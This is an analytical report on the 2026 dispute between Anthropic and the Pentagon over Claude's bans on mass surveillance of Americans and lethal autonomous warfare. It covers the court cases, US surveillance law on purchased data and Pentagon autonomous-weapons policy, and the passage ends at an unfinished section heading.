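# Whether AI companies' restrictions on military use can check government surveillance and autonomous weapons

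## What the restrictions are and how the 2026 dispute arose

Companies that build large AI models set usage restrictions, which are terms that forbid customers to use a model for a stated purpose. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, forbids its military customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a country's own residents in bulk, without suspicion of each person. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since that September) told Anthropic to drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and a year later the Pentagon had moved its work to other suppliers.

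Restrictions like these can limit what a government does to a degree, but usually not for long. They can slow a government down, bring a disagreement into public view and make officials pay for a replacement. They are much less likely to stop a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere. They are most effective when a statute imposes the same limits, because a government can change its suppliers more easily than it can change the law.

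People who accept all of this still disagree about whether companies should restrict military use of their AI. Some see the restrictions as a needed backstop, because legislators wrote most surveillance and weapons law before they had to consider AI. Others argue that a private company's limits are too weak to rely on, or that a company should not set limits on a military that answers to elected officials.

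### From the lab to the agency

Analysts on military networks usually get access to Claude through other companies rather than directly from Anthropic. Anthropic trains the model, and a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on servers that the government has approved for sensitive data. An integrator then builds the model into a product for the agency. In the best-known case, the integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Its Maven Smart System helps the military manage data for its operations in the Middle East, and Claude was one of the main tools inside it, according to CNBC reporting that The Next Web (2026) cited in March.

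The lab has little control over a model once it has delivered it for military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought over its exclusion, gives the fullest public account. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and takes no further part in deploying it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone may use it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Afterwards, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model does not change by itself, so to update it Anthropic has to train a new one that replaces it completely.

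The route also determines who agrees to the restrictions. Anthropic's platform partners agreed to the usage policy for Pentagon work, so at least some of the limits reached the Pentagon as terms in a contract between two companies. A dissatisfied government can therefore press the lab to change its terms or have the integrator switch to a different model. Switching may take little effort in Palantir's software. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, explained that the users who build applications choose which models to run.

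### Policy, contract and training

News coverage often uses "guardrails" or "red lines" for three different things: public usage policies, negotiated contract terms and trained behaviour. The company writes a usage policy alone, applies it to everyone who accepts its terms, and can change it without anyone's agreement. A negotiated contract term needs the customer's agreement, and neither side can change it without the other. Trained behaviour is what the company has trained the model to do or refuse, and the model's refusals don't depend on what the policy or contract allows.

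Anthropic's commercial product combines a usage policy and trained behaviour with software that looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the versions Anthropic makes for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot interrupt anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for military customers is also looser. As of January 2026 it let the Pentagon's platform partners use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection, but it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

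In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Staff noticed these built-in limits at once because their work stopped, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A contractual ban, by contrast, does not itself block prompts, so a Pentagon analyst who used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose might get a good answer, and Anthropic would have no direct way to find out.

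The 2026 dispute involved both kinds of limit. The Pentagon's demand concerned contract wording, while its later justification for punishing Anthropic drew on Claude's trained behaviour. Lawfare summarises the government's case as distrust of the company and concern that undisclosed guardrails built into Claude could endanger troops and civilians.

### What would make a restriction a check

In this report, a check is something that prevents, delays or exposes a government action, or makes it more burdensome. Prevention, the hardest of these to achieve, means the government never takes the action. Delay means it acts later, after it has found, tested and approved another model. Exposure means the public, the legislature or a court learns of something that would otherwise have stayed inside a department. The added burden can be expense, staff time, a worse tool or political trouble.

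A restriction that fails at prevention can still achieve exposure. Contract talks between a ministry and a software supplier rarely interest anyone outside the trade, but these drew public statements from the president and two lawsuits, and the Pentagon's emails with its supplier ended up in a court record. The restrictions therefore brought the dispute into public view, whatever happened afterwards to Claude's place on military networks.

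None of the four effects matters much if the government did not want to do what a restriction forbids, or if the law already prevented it. The Pentagon says both are true of the two restrictions. If it is right, the bans neither hinder the Pentagon nor protect anyone.

For a restriction to work as a check, five conditions have to hold.

1. Coverage. The wording must reach the use that people are worried about. A ban on "mass surveillance" achieves nothing if the agency's lawyers can classify the programme as something else.
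2. Enforceability. Someone must be able to detect a breach after the model has left the lab, and then do something about it.
3. Resistance to substitution. Substitution is the government's replacement of a refusing supplier with another supplier, an open model (one that anybody can download and run) or a system of its own. If that is quick and cheap, a refusal changes only who gets paid.
4. Survival of retaliation. A government is a customer, but it is also a regulator and a prosecutor, and it can make refusal ruinous.
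5. The company's own resolve. What a company writes alone it can delete alone, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to do so.

Prevention requires all five conditions, but the weaker effects require fewer. A company that is easily replaced can still expose a plan by refusing publicly, and can make the government spend some months replacing it. A company that quietly gives up its own rule achieves none of the four effects.

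### The dispute, 2024 to 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. After an 18-month vetting process, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions were in place the whole time, and the district court found no sign that the Pentagon then regarded them as a security problem. An Anthropic spokesperson noted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Claude was also the first model of its kind on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who ran the negotiations, later called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake.

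The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such clauses are also worded as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

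Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails and draft wording on 4 December. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that day that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. This became one of the Pentagon's lasting grievances, and Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, granting exceptions by telephone would let a company employee decide whether to allow them, which officials understandably disliked.

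On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by ordering officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. From then on Anthropic was asking for an exemption from a rule that covered all its competitors. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies, while Hegseth said publicly that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By mid-February Axios was reporting that the Pentagon had threatened to punish Anthropic.

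When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would immediately declare the company a supply chain risk, formally finding that it endangered national security systems and excluding it from certain defence work. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government order companies to prioritise or supply goods for national defence.

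The remark about other vendors was only partly true of classified systems, which mattered most. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts and had agreed to "lawful" use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But xAI had only that week become the second company approved for classified settings. The Pentagon was therefore threatening to drop its established supplier on classified networks when it had just one newly approved alternative.

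Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon argued that federal law and its own policies already bar both uses, and that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military decisions. Michael said in a television interview that evening that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

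The two sides were arguing about who decides on uses that had not yet come up, not about a particular programme. The district court's statement of facts describes no occasion on which the Pentagon used Claude, or asked to use it, for either forbidden purpose. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, but the restrictions allowed that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

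At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Secretary Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, while requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

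After the announcement, Michael signed off on a four-page memorandum on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March under two separate laws. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is narrower and concerns the Pentagon's own national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713), is broader. Anthropic received notice under both laws on 4 March but, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the full FASCSA determination until 19 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

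There was no agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon said publicly that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). The same day, the department's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also extended the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies. At the time, the armed forces were relying on Claude, through Maven, in operations in Iran.

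Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route to judicial review. In August, the district court in California ruled against the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

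The government was still willing at times to work with Anthropic during the dispute. In April, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy it.

The removal of Claude went ahead anyway. The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon was saying it had stopped using Anthropic products. On 11 October Sankar said on CBS that Claude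 had "already been replaced" by models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and by open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, with no operational impact.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound painless. Michael had led the failed talks. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the software in which customers switch models, and he credited that ability with its commercial growth. The dates are better evidence than either man's description. With a presidential order behind it, the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, once the only model it relied on. That delay does not show that anyone put off a surveillance programme or an autonomous weapon because Anthropic refused.

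## Domestic surveillance: what the law permits and what a company's ban adds

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans can change what the Pentagon does only where that surveillance would otherwise be legal. In late 2026, a good deal of such surveillance is legal, as long as the government buys the data or collects it abroad. Police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location records, but no statute stops a defence agency from buying the location records of millions of people from a data broker, a company that compiles and sells personal records.

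### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Under the Supreme Court's test, the government generally carries out a search when it intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. It then usually needs a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment binds only the government, so a weather app that records its users' locations does not breach it.

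For decades, the Fourth Amendment mostly stopped protecting information once a person gave it to a business. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the amendment did not protect a customer's bank records, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that it did not protect the phone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, which reasons that people who give information to a company accept that the company may pass it on. Applied to smartphones, the doctrine would leave almost everything they store on cloud servers open to the government.

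The Court made a large exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police needed a warrant to demand seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court reasoned that people carry their phones nearly all the time and that phone companies' records cover everyone, so police can pick a suspect today and trace that person's past movements. It did not decide whether police needed a warrant for shorter periods.

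The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, four months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google produce data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. The government argued that obtaining so little location data was not a search, and that users had let Google have the data. The Court rejected both arguments. Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter* because they placed a phone to within about twenty metres every two minutes or so. The Court also reasoned that people who use an ordinary phone service are not sharing their movements in the usual sense of wanting someone to see them.

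Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw a test from the decision. A court should ask how sensitive the data is and whether the person shared the data because they wanted the company to use it. On that reading, the Fourth Amendment probably also covers emails, browsing records and health logs, even when a company stores them.

### Data that agencies buy

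The Supreme Court has not decided whether the government can avoid the warrant requirement by buying records. In both Carpenter and Chatrie, police had compelled a company to produce them. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts still have not squarely ruled on whether buying location data from a broker is equivalent to compelling a company to hand it over.

The main privacy statutes also leave unsettled whether agencies may buy personal data without a warrant. The fullest account of these statutes in the Anthropic litigation is *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which includes a brief supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from companies that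 carry or store communications, but it does not apply to data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of surveillance and physical search, but it does not explicitly cover purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that they fall outside it. The brief is advocacy, but *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article written before *Chatrie*, also concludes that warrantless purchases break no existing statute.

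In a January 2021 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which analysts could search with approval from agency officials. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that shows every tracked phone inside an area marked on a map and lets the user follow one of them elsewhere. The company X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code and sold the data to military customers. Its sources included a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the Pentagon have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal a person's web browsing.

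According to Lawfare, government lawyers usually defend these purchases by arguing that the government can buy any data that anyone else can. Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data* quotes a report to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The report accepted that under Carpenter the police generally need a warrant to get one person's location history from a phone company, but explained that agencies treat the same information as publicly available, and buy it, because brokers sell it openly. The DIA calls Carpenter a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases or national security work. ODNI has also suggested that a seller may be able to consent to the sale without asking the person the data describes.

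Chatrie makes that last argument harder to defend. If phone users do not really share their movements with Google, it is difficult to see how they share them with a broker they have never heard of. Laperruque and Ringrose make a similar argument, though Laperruque works at CDT and signed its brief. The law firm ZwillGen is more cautious, noting that the Court did not settle when data is "truly shared" or what kind of consent is enough. Those are the questions that matter for an app that sells its users' locations with their nominal agreement. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also defends its purchases on the ground that the data is tied to advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious because a buyer can often work out whose identifier it is.

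A court ruling on data purchases could take years. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people can show that an agency bought theirs. Court cases are also slow, and the Supreme Court ruled in Chatrie seven years after the warrant was issued. Until a court rules on purchases, agencies can act on their own reading of the law.

### Collection abroad and the Pentagon's own rules

The government also obtains Americans' communications without buying them. Section 702 of FISA lets the NSA and other agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and US communications companies must help by law. A court approves the programme once a year but does not approve each target. The ACLU and CDT put the number of targets at nearly 300,000 and the number of communications collected each year at hundreds of millions. When a target exchanges messages with someone in the United States, the agency gets both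 sides of the conversation. It can keep the messages for years, and analysts can search them for Americans' communications without a warrant.

Congress let section 702 expire in June 2026, but collection was still continuing at the end of the year. The law allows collection until the court's latest yearly approval ends, even if the law itself has lapsed (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of 20 November, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, and a warrant requirement was one of their main goals.

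Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of the NSA's collection outside the United States. No court approves this collection. It brings in Americans' data because their messages and files often pass through other countries or sit on servers there. News reports from 2013 and 2014 described the NSA gathering nearly 5 billion phone-location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day. Those figures are too old to show the present volume, but they show how much collection the government has considered lawful.

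The Pentagon's intelligence agencies also follow DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, which the ACLU and CDT still described as current in March 2026. It allows the agencies to deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe that a departmental function requires it. The manual counts anything the public can buy or subscribe to as publicly available, including a data broker's location files. Under a 2024 ODNI framework, agencies are to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as their mission and administrative needs allow.

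The president can rewrite the executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its manual, without a vote in Congress. A contract that permits all lawful uses would then permit whatever the new versions allowed. A fixed ban would stay the same, so it adds a safeguard even where today's rules are strict.

### What AI changes

Most of these powers are older than large language models, but the labour they required used to limit their use. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) recalls that people could take some comfort from knowing that even a government that recorded their conversations did not have the capacity to pay attention to them. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions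 of Americans was once "computationally impractical" but is now trivial.

A conventional program can easily list the phones that were near a building, but it does much worse with a mix of location points, forum posts, purchases and court filings, which someone has to read and interpret. A language model can work through all of these together. The ACLU and CDT give the example of a purchased dataset that tracks thousands of phones without naming their owners. AI could match the phones to names by comparing their movements with other records, then add information from those records. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists some of the information federal agents could combine with commercial data, including Social Security, tax and banking records and firearms purchase histories.

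Reading records in bulk with AI has become cheap. If an agency held 100,000 tokens of records on each of about 260 million American adults, the collection would total 26 trillion tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for, and each is about three-quarters of an English word. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read the whole collection once for roughly $26 million, about an eighth of the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

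A human analyst would take far longer than the model, needing five hours to read one person's records (about 75,000 words at 250 words a minute). Reading everyone's records would take 1.3 billion hours, or a year's work for 650,000 full-time analysts. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $65 billion, 2,500 times as much as the model.

| | Language model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Records per adult | 100,000 tokens | about 75,000 words |
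| Total for 260 million adults | 26 trillion tokens | 1.3 billion hours |
| Assumed price | $1 per million tokens | $100,000 per analyst per year |
| Cost of one reading | $26 million | $65 billion |

The price of the model hardly affects the conclusion. At $10 per million tokens, the job would cost $260 million, which the Pentagon could still afford. The amount of data matters more. The Google records in Chatrie logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, or 263,000 times a year. If each entry took 20 tokens, a year of raw location data would be more than 5 million tokens per person, and reading everyone's would cost about $1.4 billion. An agency would more likely use ordinary software to reduce each person's data to a list of places and times, and give the model only the list.

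The calculation leaves out the cost of buying the data, producing the profiles and checking them. Checking could be the most expensive part. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of adults, the agency would have 2.6 million false leads. It could hire thousands of analysts to check them, or act on the list unchecked and leave innocent people to deal with the results. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with face recognition. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after the software misidentified them.

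Anthropic also gave Claude's unreliability as a reason for its ban. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company was concerned that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". This argument is narrower than the one about democratic values, and better models could eventually make it obsolete.

### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

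Anthropic and the Pentagon gave opposite accounts of the law on the same day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was the purchase of records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, which may be harmless individually but which AI can assemble into a full picture of anyone's life. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "(which is illegal)". Michael added that the department would always follow the law, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen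 AI Use Restrictions*.

Parnell was right about some kinds of surveillance. Section 702 does not let agencies target Americans, and Chatrie made clear that police need a warrant to compel a company to hand over even a few hours of phone location data. But his claim doesn't hold for purchased data. No statute forbids a defence agency to buy location data on millions of Americans, the Pentagon's manual treats data for sale as publicly available, and the DIA has bought such data. Parnell may have been using "surveillance" in a narrower sense that excludes analysing data an agency already holds. If so, his statement could be accurate, but it would give no assurance about the kind of programme Amodei had described.

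Press accounts of the talks suggest that purchased data was the main obstacle. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* summarises a New York Times report that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including location and browsing histories. The Atlantic's longer list included chatbot queries, search histories and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA if the Pentagon made a binding promise to keep the model away from Americans' unclassified commercial data. The Pentagon turned the offer down. Parameter, relaying a Financial Times report, says the talks collapsed when officials asked Anthropic to remove wording about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

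These accounts are second-hand, and some of the original sources were anonymous, but the accounts are consistent with each other and with the law. A promise to leave commercial data alone would have barred the Pentagon from something it could lawfully do, while a promise not to break the law would have added no new restriction. The Pentagon offered compromise wording near the end. Anthropic complained, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), that the wording came with legal language allowing the safeguards to "be disregarded at will".

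The Pentagon could want this permission without planning to profile the population. The Spokesman-Review notes that government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it didn't use open sources on its adversaries. Commercial datasets often mix foreigners and Americans. An analyst searching a worldwide advertising dataset for a foreign officer's phone would probably have to process data from many American phones, and a strict ban on bulk commercial data could rule out that search. This practical problem is the best argument against Anthropic's wording, but it does not support the claim that the law already prevents mass surveillance.

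The meaning of "all lawful uses" also depends on who decides what is lawful. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved StellarWind, an NSA warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public saw their legal reasoning only years later. The NSA later collected nearly all domestic phone records under a secret interpretation of the word "relevant" in section 215 of the Patriot Act. People who sue over surveillance often struggle to show that an agency watched them, and even if they can, the government can ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. A use can therefore be treated as lawful for years because the government's own lawyers have approved it and no court has examined it.

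Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up also needs some qualification, because it suggests that legislators have overlooked the problem. Congress has known about data purchases for years. Wyden has called them "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment", as Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* reports, and members of both parties have proposed bills to stop them. Anthropic's ban therefore covers a gap that Congress has seen and left open. This makes the ban more important, since no statute seems to be on its way, but also harder to present as a stopgap until legislators notice the problem.

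### What the ban leaves out

The ban does not protect foreigners abroad, and would not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to profile another country's population. The military usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei's statement also supports such analysis where it is lawful. Whether the ban protects foreigners living in the United States is less clear. The court record describes a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans", while Amodei's statement refers to "domestic" surveillance. The second description covers a student from India living in Texas, but the first may not.

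Americans who communicate with people abroad are also only partly protected. If the NSA is allowed to use Claude on FISA material, Claude could analyse messages between Americans and foreign targets that the agency collected under section 702. The ACLU and CDT support Anthropic but acknowledge in a footnote that this raises "important questions" about where the company has drawn its lines. The Cato Institute considers section 702 a much smaller threat than commercial data, which would make Anthropic's offer a reasonable trade. But section 702 supplies the contents of private messages, which are more intimate than most of what brokers sell.

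Targeted surveillance also falls outside the ban. An analyst could ask Claude to assemble one journalist's bought location history, browsing records and social media posts, and this would not be "mass" surveillance in any ordinary sense. The analyst could then do the same for the journalist's contacts, and then for the contacts of those contacts. At some point this would become mass surveillance, but the word "mass" doesn't specify how many people must be included.

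The vagueness of "mass surveillance" causes trouble for both sides. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that any mass data collection an AI looks at is mass surveillance "by simple definition". A senior official complained of a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions and considered them unworkable. Many plausible requests fall between monitoring one suspect and monitoring the whole adult population. An agency might want to examine every phone that visited a naval base in a month, to look for a foreign agent, or every phone at a protest. Asaro's definition would cover both, but a Pentagon lawyer might say that neither was mass surveillance because each had a limited purpose.

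Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by naming types of data. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the company's aim as stopping the use of Claude to spy on Americans, particularly by analyzing records such as their locations. The disputed phrase about "bulk acquired data" would also have reduced the uncertainty, because how an agency obtained data is easier to establish than whether a project counts as "mass". If the agency had bought the phone data in bulk, the phrase would have covered both the naval base and the protest. This wording was therefore both clearer and more restrictive, and the Pentagon reportedly wanted it removed.

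Finally, the disputed ban was part of the usage policy for Pentagon work. Civilian agencies used Claude on other terms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, used it under the stricter commercial terms. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Yet civilian agencies do much of the surveillance that directly affects people inside the country. The FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Homeland Security all buy data from brokers. ICE uses AI to find leads for immigration enforcement, and Customs and Border Protection has a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon does not prevent these agencies from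 doing this with other companies' software.

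## Autonomous weapons: what the rules require and what a company's ban adds

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is stricter than US law and Pentagon policy, neither of which forbids autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may build and use them if senior officials approve, and some kinds do not need that approval. But the ban covers few of the ways a military uses a language model, because a person usually makes the final decision to strike. It did not cover the work Claude reportedly did in the 2026 war with Iran, which included identifying targets.

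### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version that applied during the dispute with Anthropic is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can fire without the operator's input.

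A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person keeps control over the choice of target. That choice has to be fairly specific. An operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but sending a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the machine.

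Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). US policy does not require a "human in the loop" who approves each attack, though many people assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed this out and noted that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. A commander could arguably exercise appropriate judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

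Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, who ran the talks with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post.

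The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they need results from realistic tests and a completed legal review. If a service later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it must seek approval again.

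Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects.

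The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group that wants tighter limits on these weapons, called the waiver a significant loophole.

### A policy that the Pentagon can rewrite

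Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the Pentagon had granted waivers. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months whether any weapon had entered the revised process and got no clear answer. The Pentagon was still saying little about it in June 2026.

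The directive is executive policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it as freely as it can its surveillance manual. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as both a call for closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands and a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails.

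A yearly review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but the 90-day deadline drew more criticism. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, asked whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the risks of such a quick rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

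The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the rewrite on time, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules. Either way, the Pentagon is expanding its plans for autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command suggests that the Pentagon expects to use many more of these weapons, though it does not by itself mean less human judgment.

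### The law of war and the UN talks

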